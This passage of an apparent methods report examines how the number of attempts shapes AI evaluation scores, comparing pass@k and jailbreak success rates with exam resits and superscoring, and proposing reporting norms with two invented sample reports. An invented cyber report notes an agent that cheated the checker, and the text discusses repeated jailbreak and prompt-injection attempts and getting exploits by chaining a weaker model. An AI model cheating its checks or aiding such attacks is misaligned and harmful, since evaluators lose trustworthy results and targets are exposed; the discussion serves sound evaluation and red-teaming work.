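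Kaur's rule of counting a human tester's whole campaign as one trial also suits automated attackers that adapt. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model acting as the attacker can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, see which requests the safeguards blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation. An automatic check then determines whether the attacker reached its goal. Each series of calls produces one result, so with Anthropic's eight series per model, k can be at most eight, even though the series could include up to 3,200 calls in total.

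Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. If these had been independent attempts, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. But each request built on the last, so there were far fewer independent trials. In four sessions, the testers obtained an exploit by having a weaker model finish the work. These sessions count as successes only if the threat model allows the attacker a second model.

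After 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### Accounts, bans and other limits on attempts

Real attackers may also get fewer attempts than the test allows. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive because attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

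Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. Someone with one account then has at most a 17% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 60% for someone who can make 90 attempts without being banned. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%. Bans therefore work well only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can recognize when one person is using several.

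People who download a model face no such limits. They can repeat a request to Beam or Llama as often as their computers allow, set the temperature and check the responses automatically. Success over a large number of attempts is therefore the relevant measure for these models. ASR@1000 may describe an attack that nobody could carry out on a model available only through a monitored service.

Prompt injection adds another way to repeat an attack. An attacker who can't try the same target twice may still send one email to a thousand people. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. But the results aren't independent, because a message that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others that use the same model. The likely outcomes are therefore many successes or none. The average number of victims can be the same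 as if the results were independent, but the worst case is far worse.

### When one attempt is enough

ASR@1 is the right measure for ordinary users, because most of them ask once and act on the answer. Multiplying it by the number of requests also gives the expected number of harmful responses across a service, even if some users repeat their requests.

Anthropic's main test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. On the company's own website, where the model also receives safety instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.53% of the time. For developers who use the model without these instructions, the rate was 94.67%. These averages indicate what responses people will normally see in each setting.

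Jailbreak success rates measured with one attempt per request are a poor guide to what a persistent person can get. If an average of 0.47% of single attempts succeed, 100 attempts at each request could succeed on anywhere from 0.47% of requests, if the same few always work and the rest never do, to 38%, if every request has the same chance on each independent attempt.

Developers sometimes already have the data to narrow this range. To test whether Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding tasks, Anthropic ran each of 61 requests ten times and reported an average refusal rate of 90.3%. The 59 or so successful runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once could be anywhere from about 10% to 97%. Anthropic could calculate the exact share from the same 610 runs, but the system card gives only the average.

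## What educational testing has learned about retakes and superscores

Examiners had to deal with repeated attempts long before AI evaluators did. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* (Burr, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) traces the history back to the Chinese imperial examinations of 605, which candidates could take any number of times, but only once every three years. Today many American students take a college admissions test several times, and doctors can resit professional exams they have failed. Colleges and licensing bodies therefore have to decide which score to use and whether a pass on the sixth attempt should count for as much as a pass on the first.

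### Four ways to combine scores

Colleges that receive several scores from one applicant mostly use the last score, the average, the highest total from a single sitting, or a *superscore*, which combines the best result in each section across all sittings. Each of these rules has a counterpart in model testing. The table shows each rule's expected result for a model that makes five runs of a 100-task test and has a 50% chance of success on every task.

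| Rule | Counterpart in model testing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Last | The most recent run | 50% |
| Average | The mean of all runs, which estimates pass@1 | 50% |
| Highest | The best of five runs | 56% |
| Superscore, task by task | pass@5 | 97% |

The superscore is so much higher than the best run because it uses the best result on each of the 100 tasks, while the best run is chosen only once. Grouping the tasks into larger sections lowers the score because there are fewer results to choose. If the evaluator kept the best result in each section, the expected score would be about 62% with four sections of 25 tasks and about 68% with ten sections of ten.

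Pass@k is the most extreme form of superscore, with each task as its own section. An admissions test has only a few sections, each with many questions, so good and bad luck largely cancel out within a section. Evidence that colleges can trust superscores is therefore weak support for trusting pass@k.

### Superscores and college grades

Superscores keep a student's lucky results and drop the unlucky ones, so it seems obvious that they should exaggerate ability. Mattern, Radunzel and colleagues (2018), in *How Should Colleges Treat Multiple Admissions Test Scores?*, tested this against first-year college grades. All four rules predicted grades about equally well, with correlations of around 0.40. (A correlation of that size accounts for about 16% of the variation in grades.)

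They also checked whether the predictions were wrong for students who had taken the test many times. These students earned higher grades than their scores predicted, whereas they should have earned lower ones if superscores were mostly luck. The table shows the errors that *Does Superscoring Increase Subgroup Differences?* (Mattern and Radunzel, 2019) reports for students with an average ACT score of 23, on a scale of 1 to 36. Each error is how far grades were above or below the prediction, in grade points.

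| Times tested | Last | Average | Highest | Superscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +0.14 | +0.19 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| 4 or more | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.23 | +0.19 |

Every scoring rule underestimates students who retake often, but superscoring does so the least. It gives these students the largest bonus, which happens to correct part of the error. Among American students who finished high school in 2018, those who had taken the ACT at least four times had an average superscore of 25.6 and an average last score of 23.9.

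Mattern and Radunzel suggest that motivation explains the pattern. Students who give up several Saturdays to improve a score may also be more likely to ask questions in class and visit professors during office hours. A superscore could then overstate what students know but still predict their grades, because it also reflects persistence.

This is plausible, but they leave it as a hypothesis for future research. Their figures suggest another possibility, which is that retakers come from better-off families. Of the students whose parents had studied beyond a bachelor's degree, 62% took the test more than once, compared with 36% of those whose parents had not attended college. Family support might help students both retake the test and get good grades.

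The brief comes from ACT, which runs the test and encourages colleges to consider superscoring. ACT has a financial interest in the answer, since superscoring gives students a reason to pay for another sitting. However, Mattern and Radunzel also cite a 1986 study of the SAT, the rival test, that found similar results.

Students have unequal access to retakes, but switching from last scores to superscores widened the gaps between groups by an average of only 0.17 points on the 36-point scale. In an earlier simulation, the mix of gender, race and parental income in an admitted class was the same under all four rules. Mattern and Radunzel warn that this could change if students' retake patterns changed. More than half of the 2018 group had taken the test only once, so superscoring couldn't change their scores.

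### Luck and learning

When someone passes a professional exam on a later attempt, the usual concern is whether they have improved or were only lucky. Pass rates alone aren't enough to tell. *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts* shows that extra attempts change the pass rate even when nobody's ability changes, and that whether it rises or falls depends on how the examiner counts.

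Suppose half of the candidates have a 90% chance of passing on each attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. On the first attempt, 50% pass. If everyone who failed tries once more, 59% of candidates will have passed, but only 39% of all attempts will have succeeded, because weak candidates make most of the second attempts. An exam board could truthfully report an improvement by counting candidates or a decline by counting attempts. The same ambiguity affects model tests that stop at the first success on each task.

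Scores usually rise on a retest. Rosenfeld, Tannenbaum and Wesley (1995), in *Policy Issues With Psychometric Implications*, summarize Kulik, Kulik and Bangert's 1984 analysis of 40 studies. The gains are in standard deviations, so a gain of 1 would move an average test-taker past about 84% of first-time test-takers.

| Practice | Same questions again | New questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
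| One practice test | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Longest series of practice tests | 1.89 | 0.74 |

These were tests of aptitude and school achievement. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no such research on licensing exams, where the results might differ. In *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, a later review for Health Education England, McLachlan put the typical gain at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, with smaller gains on later attempts. A separate analysis of 107 studies found an average gain of about 0.25 standard deviations.

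Part of such a gain is *regression to the mean*. People who fail an exam have, on average, had worse luck than usual, so their next score tends to be higher even if they learn nothing. McLachlan cites an estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for this effect in professional exams, which would be a third to a half of a typical gain.

Remembering the questions seems to help surprisingly little on exams that test knowledge, because someone who didn't know an answer the first time often still doesn't know it. McLachlan describes an experiment in which 541 radiographers who had failed a certification exam were randomly assigned either the same paper or a new one. Those who got the same paper answered faster but did not score higher.

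*CAT*, a short note on computer-adaptive tests, gives a closer parallel to asking a model the same question twice. It reports on 178 candidates who saw some of their old questions again. On average, each changed four wrong answers to right ones and three right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of one. A superscore that counted the better answer to each question would have shown a gain of four.

### Seventy thousand attempts at one exam

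The best evidence of real improvement comes from the exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom. It has two written parts and a clinical one, and since 1999 candidates have been allowed unlimited attempts at each. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, analyzed 70,856 attempts at the first part by 39,335 candidates, two of whom had tried it 26 times.

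On average, candidates were still improving at their tenth attempt. On the second written part, improvement continued to the fourth attempt, and on the clinical part to the sixth. McManus and Ludka also had a way to separate learning from regression to the mean. The average first-attempt mark was about four percentage points below the pass mark, so candidates who failed by less than that were above average. If only luck were involved, they should have done slightly worse the next time, but they did better.

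The gains became smaller with each attempt and approached a maximum. McManus and Ludka describe this with a curve:

level at attempt n = m − (m − s) × e^(b(n − 1))

Here s is the candidate's starting level, m is the maximum, and b is a negative number that determines how quickly the candidate approaches m. For the first part, the averages were s = −4.6, m = 9.8 and b = −0.318, with marks measured from the pass mark. A candidate with these values starts 4.6 marks below the pass mark, is still 0.7 below it on the second attempt and is 2.2 above it on the third. The candidate's tenth attempt is only about 0.3 marks better than the ninth.

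The maximum varies widely between candidates, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If the maximums follow a bell curve, about a fifth of candidates have a maximum below the pass mark and could pass only by luck. Many candidates dropped out after failing, so the estimates for late attempts come from the small group who kept trying. Those who dropped out might have improved less.

Luck alone is unlikely to get someone through a long exam, even over many attempts. McManus and Ludka mention a South Korean woman who passed the theory part of her driving test on the 950th attempt. The test had 40 questions and a pass mark of 60%. If each question had four options, blind guessing would have had about a 0.3% chance of producing at least one pass in 950 attempts, so she had almost certainly learned something. (McManus and Ludka give longer odds, but for exceeding the pass mark instead of reaching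 it.) Luck matters far more for candidates just below the pass mark, who need only a few more correct answers.

### When nobody learns

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, calculated how repeats would affect pass/fail decisions if candidates learned nothing between attempts. They used the results of 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written exams and a practical one and could repeat each twice. From the scores and the reliability of each exam, they estimated how many students were truly below the required standard and how many of those would pass.

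| Policy | Unqualified students who pass | Qualified students who fail |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 17% | 3.5% |
| Two repeats of each exam | 53% | 0.2% |

In the model, only 2.3% of students fall below the standard, which is three or four people out of 147, but more than half of them would eventually pass all three exams. In a group of this size, allowing repeats would let about one more unqualified student pass and keep nearly five qualified students from failing. Whether repeats are worth allowing depends on how much more harm it does to gain an unqualified doctor than to lose a qualified one.

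McManus and Ludka measured learning between attempts, whereas this result assumes there is none, so the two don't contradict each other. Real students usually study before a resit, so 53% is probably too high for them. A resampled model learns nothing between attempts, so the assumption is realistic for AI tests.

### Raising the pass mark

McManus and Ludka conclude that a fair exam would need a pass mark that rises with each attempt. According to McLachlan, Millman had suggested something similar in 1989. Grabovsky and Wainer (2017), in *A Guide for Setting the Cut-Scores to Minimize Weighted Classification Errors*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. The more retakes an exam allows, the higher the pass mark must be to minimize the weighted total of wrongful passes and wrongful failures.

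The pass@k formula gives the size of the increase. An unqualified candidate with a 10% chance of wrongly passing on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, chance of passing at least once in six attempts. To keep the total at 10%, the chance per attempt has to fall to 1 − 0.9^(1/6), or 1.7%.

If a candidate's exam scores vary around their true level in a bell curve, a 10% chance of passing on one attempt means the pass mark is 1.28 standard errors above that level. To lower the chance to 1.7%, the pass mark has to rise by about 0.8 standard errors, to 2.11 above that level.

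| Attempts allowed | Wrongful pass at the original mark | Chance per attempt that keeps the total at 10% | Increase in the pass mark, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 47% | 1.7% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% | 1.28 |

The pass mark rises slowly because extreme luck is rare. In one of McManus and Ludka's models, marks on the first part varied by about 4.5 points between attempts for reasons other than steady improvement. If that is used as the standard error, the pass mark would rise by 3.7 points for six attempts. Candidates gained 4.2 points on average between their first and second attempts, so a typical candidate would make up that increase with one resit.

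The table uses the same higher mark for every attempt. An examiner could instead raise the mark gradually, allowing a 5% chance of a wrongful pass on the first attempt, 2.5% on the second, and half the previous chance on each later attempt. The total would stay below 10% however many attempts a candidate made. The pass mark would be 0.36 standard errors above the original on the first attempt, 0.68 on the second and 0.96 on the third. The first attempt needs a higher mark than an exam without resits because, if it alone carried a 10% chance of a wrongful pass, raising the mark on later attempts could not reduce the total below 10%.

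A higher pass mark also makes it harder for qualified candidates to pass on any one attempt, but they can retake the test. The next table compares the unqualified candidate above with a qualified one whose true level is half a standard error above the original pass mark, assuming neither learns anything between attempts.

| Rule | Unqualified candidate passes | Qualified candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
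| One attempt, original mark | 10% | 69% |
| Up to six attempts, original mark | 47% | almost 100% |
| Up to six attempts, higher mark | 10% | 94% |
| Average of six attempts, original mark | under 0.1% | 89% |

With the higher mark, allowing six attempts is no more likely to pass an unqualified candidate than allowing one, and a qualified candidate is much more likely to pass. Averaging prevents wrongful passes even better because it counts the failed attempts as well as the successful one. Burr and colleagues argue that resits should have higher pass marks where they exist, but they would prefer something closer to averaging, which is to replace high-stakes exams with many smaller assessments and combine the results. Averaging is less suitable for people who are still learning, because their early scores lower the average even after they improve.

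Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, warn that raising the pass mark for repeat candidates could also conflict with equal protection, the American legal principle that the state must treat people in similar situations alike. Two candidates could give the same answers on the same day, and only the one taking the exam for the first time would pass. Margolis and colleagues list other rules that exam boards have considered, such as using a candidate's average score, most recent score, or best score within a set period.

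They also quote the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's shared guidelines, which prioritize consistent pass/fail decisions over precise scores for licensing and certification. The Heidelberg exams show why the two can differ. Each had a respectable reliability of over 0.75, yet Möltner and colleagues estimate that 60% to 65% of students who failed one of them would have passed an equivalent exam. Most of those who failed were close to the pass mark, where a small error changes the result.

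### Limits on retakes

A simpler way to reduce the effect of luck is to limit the number of attempts. The limits vary so much that they are unlikely to all be based on evidence. Burr and colleagues found that leading British universities usually allow one resit and cap the result at the pass mark, while the Karolinska Institute in Sweden allows up to six. In 2012, McManus and Ludka reported that the US medical licensing exam set no limit, but 41 state medical boards did.

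McManus and Ludka consider any fixed limit on attempts irrational, because the chance of a lucky pass grows with every attempt from the second onward. When they wrote, Britain's medical regulator was considering a limit of six, but the chance doesn't jump at the seventh. Of the 10,951 doctors in their data who had passed all three parts, only 2.8% had needed more than six attempts at any part. A limit of six would have stopped those few but would not have prevented lucky passes on the second or third attempt, which are probably far more common.

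McLachlan instead recommends a maximum of four attempts, then at least a year of training before no more than two further attempts. He argues that candidates who have failed three or four times in quick succession are unlikely to pass soon afterwards unless they get lucky, whereas training can make them better. This seems more sensible than a permanent ban because it allows more attempts only when there is some reason to expect a different result.

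The number of attempts can itself also be informative, but its meaning depends on who retakes the test. Students who took the ACT more often got better grades than their scores predicted. Retaking the ACT may be a sign of ambition, since anyone can do it, including students who have already done well. Among doctors taking the British regulator's tests for foreign-trained applicants, those who had needed more attempts were more likely to face disciplinary action later, according to a 2017 study that McLachlan cites. Only those who fail a licensing exam have to resit it, so many attempts are a sign of difficulty.

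The number of attempts a model makes at a task is informative only if the evaluator stops at the first success. It is then like the number of times a doctor resits an exam, because a model that needs 40 attempts probably has a lower success rate on the task than one that needs a single attempt.

### How far the comparison goes

Students and models differ in most of the ways that make retakes informative or fair.

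| | Person retaking an exam | Resampled model | Agent retrying with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns between attempts | Often | No | Sometimes |
| Questions | Usually new | The same | The same |
| Cost of another attempt | A fee, time and effort | Computing | Computing, and sometimes damage |
| Who decides to try again | The person | The evaluator | The agent or its software |

The usual defense of retakes is that people improve, but this doesn't apply to a resampled model, which is no more able after its first success than before. McManus and Ludka compare passing by luck to throwing a die until it shows a six, which describes resampling well.

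The defense of superscores fails for AI models for a similar reason. Superscores predict grades well partly because retaking a test reveals something about the student, perhaps motivation or a supportive family. Evaluators decide how many attempts a model gets, so the number of attempts doesn't reveal anything comparable about the model. There is no reason to expect pass@100 to predict a model's everyday performance better than its average score does, unless its users will also make 100 attempts and can recognize a success.

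A candidate who resits an exam also gets new questions, and so has to show knowledge of the subject on a different sample of topics. A model that solves one task on its fiftieth attempt has shown only that it can solve that task. To check whether a success reflects a wider ability, AI evaluators could borrow *parallel forms* from educational testing. These are different sets of questions with the same content and difficulty. For a coding test, this would mean giving the model a fresh task of the same kind after each success.

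An agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next is more like a student, and measuring its learning raises the same problem of luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on half of a test's tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. It solves 30% on the first attempt. The failed tasks are mostly hard ones, so a clean restart would solve only 24% of them. If the agent solves 30% of them with its notes, the notes helped, even though its success rate is the same as on the first attempt. Its results with notes should therefore be compared with clean restarts on the same failed tasks. Anthropic's RNA test, which gave models an older model's reports, would have needed a comparison group with the same extra time and tokens but no reports.

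The argument for scoring everyone by the same rule applies to AI evaluations as well as admissions tests. In a 2019 survey of 115 admissions staff, Mattern and Radunzel found that 32% of those who superscored the SAT used the highest single sitting for the ACT. Under those policies, an applicant who had taken the ACT several times could lose out to an equally good one who had taken the SAT. ACT advises picking any rule but applying it to all applicants. The jailbreak comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response departed from this principle on a much larger scale.

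The adjustment for luck also applies to AI evaluations, and it is more accurate for resampled models than for people. Models have no right to equal protection, so an evaluator can set a higher standard for success on the tenth attempt than on the first. The adjustment makes sense only when extra attempts distort the score, as when a developer tries ten times to reach a reliability threshold. It does not make sense when attackers could actually make the extra attempts.

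Educational researchers also settled the argument about superscores by checking which scoring rule best predicted an outcome colleges care about, rather than which seemed fairest. AI evaluators could likewise test whether pass@1, pass@k or pass^k best predicts how often agents later complete real work without correction. The best measure might differ between uses, just as more retakes are a good sign in college admissions but a bad one in medical licensing.

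## How to report results that depend on the number of attempts

Readers can apply the formulas for repeated attempts only if a report gives the number of attempts and the method for combining them into one score. Official guidance now covers parts of this, but an evaluator could follow it and still omit details that change the result.

### What existing standards require

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria for a developer's published report, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Developers have to describe their *elicitation*, meaning how they tried to bring out the most a model can do, including "sampling/generation strategies (e.g. 'Best-of-N')". They also have to give suitable summary statistics, such as the mean or maximum, with a measure of uncertainty.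 For full credit, they have to state the number of runs.

A footnote waives the requirement to report the number of runs for best-of-n scores because the name already implies it. But "best of five" can mean the best of five answers to each question or the best of five complete runs. In the earlier comparison with superscores, the same model scored 97% under the first rule and 56% under the second.

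One of STREAM's model answers has a similar problem. The imaginary developer generates five responses per question and keeps the highest-scoring one, then generates up to three more for questions with low scores. The text doesn't explain how the extra responses affect the score. If any success counts, a question with a 10% success rate per response has a 41% chance of being solved with five responses and a 57% chance with eight.

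Another example treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks a capability, but doesn't specify how many attempts to allow or how to score them. In a separate example, a model averages 47.3% over five runs and scores 63.7% with best-of-five selection, better tools and a larger budget. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, the average would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the higher score would not.

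The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers more kinds of risk in less detail. Companies that sign it must give regulators "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how they ran and scored the tests. Their elicitation must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". That requirement should cover the number of attempts, since a persistent attacker will make many, but the rules on reporting and elicitation don't mention attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the code, does count pass@5 results as a way of adapting computing effort.

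The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 1% of runs succeed, five random samples have only a 5% chance of including a success. The code partly solves this by requiring companies to add any run that matters for understanding a risk. However, the public may see only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is optional because companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways.

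American guidance is voluntary too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They consider repeated runs essential because a single run can't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones.

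The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, has published the clearest wording on combining attempts. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things, and tells evaluators to "clearly document both the metric and the aggregation method used". But it excludes jailbreak tests and leaves most of the problems specific to agent tests to other guides, although retries and persistent attackers matter most in those two areas.

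The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on how much compute each attempt gets. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends disclosing limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and its *More compute, more capability* adds that evaluators should report a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists generating several responses and choosing the best one as an elicitation method, so a score from a well-elicited model may already include selection.

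### Eight norms for reports

The table lists eight norms that would close these gaps. The last column goes beyond existing guidance and is based on the evidence about retries, selectors and jailbreaks.

| Norm | Existing source | New element |
|---|---|---|
| State the full attempt rule | Aggregation method (International Network), sampling strategy (STREAM) | What carries over and when attempts stop |
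| Give results at several values of k | Curves over computing budgets (AISI) | Curves over attempts |
| Publish successes and attempts per task | Item-level results (NIST's draft), variation between runs (Princeton University) | Enough detail to recalculate the score |
| Name the selector and its error rate | Checks of automated graders against people (STREAM) | Separate rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections |
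| Give baselines the same number of attempts | Matched attempts in jailbreak tests (Chouldechova and colleagues) | The same rule for human baselines |
| Fix the threshold and k together in advance | Thresholds, and whether they came before the test (STREAM) | k as part of the threshold |
| Disclose discarded and rerun attempts | Records of discarded settings (International Network) | Published counts and the range of possible scores |
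| Give an upper bound with every null result | A measure of uncertainty (STREAM) | A bound that works with zero successes |

The number of runs isn't enough to describe an attempt rule. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five runs per task under each set of conditions, but allowed up to 999 submissions within a run. The software reported whether each submission was right in one version, and confirmed only that the answer had been saved in the other. Reporting only "five runs" would not distinguish the two versions or show that a model could make up to 4,995 submissions per task. A full rule can fit in a sentence or two, such as "Each model gets twenty attempts per task, each from a clean start with one submission. All twenty run regardless of earlier results, and any success counts."

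Reporting results at several values of k lets readers with different needs use the same test. A report could give the score for one attempt, for the number of attempts in the threat model, and for the largest number tested. If it also gives the number of successes and attempts for each task, readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, provided the attempts are independent. For retries with notes or feedback, the report should give the results in order, so that readers can see how often each further attempt succeeded.

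The selector's error rate matters more as attempts increase, because each attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Evaluators should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each model, since the selector may misread one model's style more often than another's. They should also disclose what information the selector had, such as the benchmark's hidden tests.

A baseline should get the same number of attempts as the model unless there is a good reason for a different number. If a report compares the best of ten model answers with the average of experts who each answered once, the model's lead may come from the nine extra answers. The comparison is still useful for judging whether a novice with ten model answers could match an expert, but the report has to show that the novice could pick the best one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal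 computing budgets, which prevents a similar problem when one model gets longer runs.

A threshold means little without k, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt. It scores 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten, so a developer who chooses k after seeing the results can decide whether the model crosses the threshold. If computing costs halve, an attacker with a fixed budget can make twice as many attempts, so the evaluator should revisit both k and the threshold. The EU code already lists a material increase in the computing available to a model as a reason to update its risk report.

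Missing runs can also change a score. If an evaluator plans 100 attempts, discards ten and gets 30 successes from the other 90, the reported rate is 33%. With all 100 runs counted, the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 40%. A report that gives this range lets readers judge whether the exclusions matter, even if they disagree with the reasons for them.

When every attempt fails, evaluators should report an upper bound on the success rate, because the usual standard error is zero. After ten failures, success rates of up to 26% remain plausible, but an evaluator who reported "0%, with a standard error of 0" would technically have given one of the measures of uncertainty that McCaslin and colleagues accept.

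### A sample report on a cyber capability test

This report is invented, including the model, the tests and all the results. It assumes a group that develops software exploits on a private copy of its target, can check each exploit by running it, and can spend $200 per target.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt rule | 20 attempts at each of 40 tasks, each from a clean start with one submission; all 20 run regardless of results |
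| Limit per attempt | 50 million tokens, at an average cost of $10 |
| Threshold, fixed in advance | pass@20 of 30% |
| Successes per task | 20 on 6 tasks, 10 on 4 tasks, 2 on 6 tasks, 1 on 4 tasks, 0 on 20 tasks |
| Results | pass@1 22%, pass@5 34%, pass@20 50%, pass^20 15% |
| Uncertainty at pass@20 | 35% to 65% for similar tasks, at 95% confidence |
| Checker | Exact match with a secret string; reviewers read all 181 passing runs and counted 5 as failures because the agent had cheated |
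| Reruns and discards | 12 reruns after server faults that occurred before the agent's first action; no other discarded runs |
| Baseline | Previous model under the same rule: pass@1 11%, pass@20 25% |
| Null results | For each of the 20 unsolved tasks, a success rate of up to 14% per attempt remains plausible |

The misleading one-line claim would be: "The model solved only 22% of tasks, below our 30% threshold for concern."

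A corrected version would read, "Our threat model assumes 20 attempts. With that many, the AI system solved 50% of tasks at least once, above the 30% threshold we had set for 20 attempts. It succeeded on 22% of single attempts."

The 22% figure is accurate, but the threshold applies to 20 attempts. The corrected claim would also mislead a company that wanted to use the model for its own security testing, because the model solved only six of the 40 tasks every time. Even 20 failed attempts at a task are weak evidence about what an attacker could do, since the model could still have up to a 95% chance of solving it within another 20.

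### A sample report on a jailbreak test

This second report is also invented. The company in it offers its model through a monitored service and expects to close most attackers' accounts by the tenth attempt. Its testers turned off account closures to see what happens on later attempts.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt rule | 50 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, each in a new conversation with a random rewording; nothing carried over |
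| Threshold, fixed in advance | ASR@10 below 20% |
| Successes per request | 10 on 5 requests, 3 on 10 requests, 1 on 15 requests, 0 on 70 requests |
| Results | ASR@1 1.9%, ASR@10 13%, ASR@50 at least 30% |
| Uncertainty at ASR@10 | 8% to 17% for similar requests, at 95% confidence |
| Judge | A language model flagged 140 of 5,000 responses; people confirmed 95 as harmful |
| Missed responses | People read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and found none harmful, so the true share could be up to 0.3% |
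| Reruns and discards | None |
| Baseline | The same requests without rewording, also 50 attempts each: ASR@50 12% |
| Null results | For each of the 70 unbroken requests, a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt remains plausible |

Here the misleading claim would be: "The model refuses 98% of harmful requests."

The corrected version is: "With ten attempts per request, our attack got at least one harmful response to 13% of requests, below the 20% limit we had set in advance. With 50 attempts, it succeeded on at least 30%."

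The model passes its test this time, but the first claim is still wrong, because 98% is the share of *attempts* that failed. A reader would probably think that only two of the 100 requests ever succeeded, when at least 30 did.

The words "at least" are needed because nobody read the other 3,860 unflagged responses. If 0.3% of them were harmful, there would be about 12 more successes, and ASR@50 would rise to 42% if each was on a different unbroken request. A judge that misses very few harmful responses can therefore still make a score over many attempts much too low. The most efficient way to reduce this uncertainty is to have people read more responses to the unbroken requests, since further successes on broken requests would not change ASR@50.

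### How to audit a published score

Most published scores come with much less detail than these examples. A reader can still narrow down what a score means in six steps:

1. Look for the number of attempts and the way they combine, starting with footnotes and appendices. If neither appears, treat the rule as unknown instead of assuming a single attempt.
2. Decide whether the claim is that the model can *ever* do the task, how *often* it does it, or that it *always* does it. Check whether the measure fits.
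3. Use the table below to convert the score into a range for the measure that fits the claim.
4. Find out who or what chose the answer that counted, and whether a user or attacker could make the same choice.
5. Check that the competing model or attack had the same number of attempts, the same budget and the same checker.
6. Compare the score with the number of runs, because some percentages are impossible.

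| Published figure | What it leaves possible | Example with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 = a | pass@k from a to 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ | 20% could mean a pass@10 of 20% to 89% |
| pass@k = b | pass@1 from 1 − (1 − b)^(1/k) to b | 60% could mean a pass@1 of 9% to 60% |
| pass^k = r | pass@1 from r to r^(1/k) | 60% could mean a pass@1 of 60% to 95% |

One end of each range assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and the other assumes that the model solves each task either every time or never. The ranges also assume independent attempts and ignore sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger. Suppose one company reports a pass@10 of 60% and another reports a pass@1 of 20%. The first model's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 9% to 60%, so it isn't clear which model is better on one attempt.

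For best-of-n selection, only the lower end of the pass@1 range is reliable. It holds because the published score can't exceed pass@n. The upper end could be too low because a bad selector may have missed many right answers, leaving the score below the model's true success rate.

The last step can reveal missing runs. Suppose a report gives an average of 71.3% for three attempts at each of 40 tasks. If each run either passes or fails, that score is impossible with 120 runs, because 85 successes would give 70.8% and 86 would give 71.7%. Five missing runs would explain it, since 82 successes in 115 runs is 71.3%. Partial credit or unequal task weights could also explain it, so a mismatch doesn't prove misconduct, but it is a reason to ask the evaluator for the counts.

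The missing details matter only if the reader's decision would change within the resulting range. In that case, the published score doesn't support the decision, and the per-task counts are the most useful thing to request.

### Do many runs cost too much?

Running long agent tests many times can be expensive, but most of the norms only require evaluators to disclose what they have already done. McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to add little work, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. An evaluator who can run only five attempts per task can still publish the counts, the results up to k = 5, and the wide upper bounds on the success rate for tasks where all five attempts failed.

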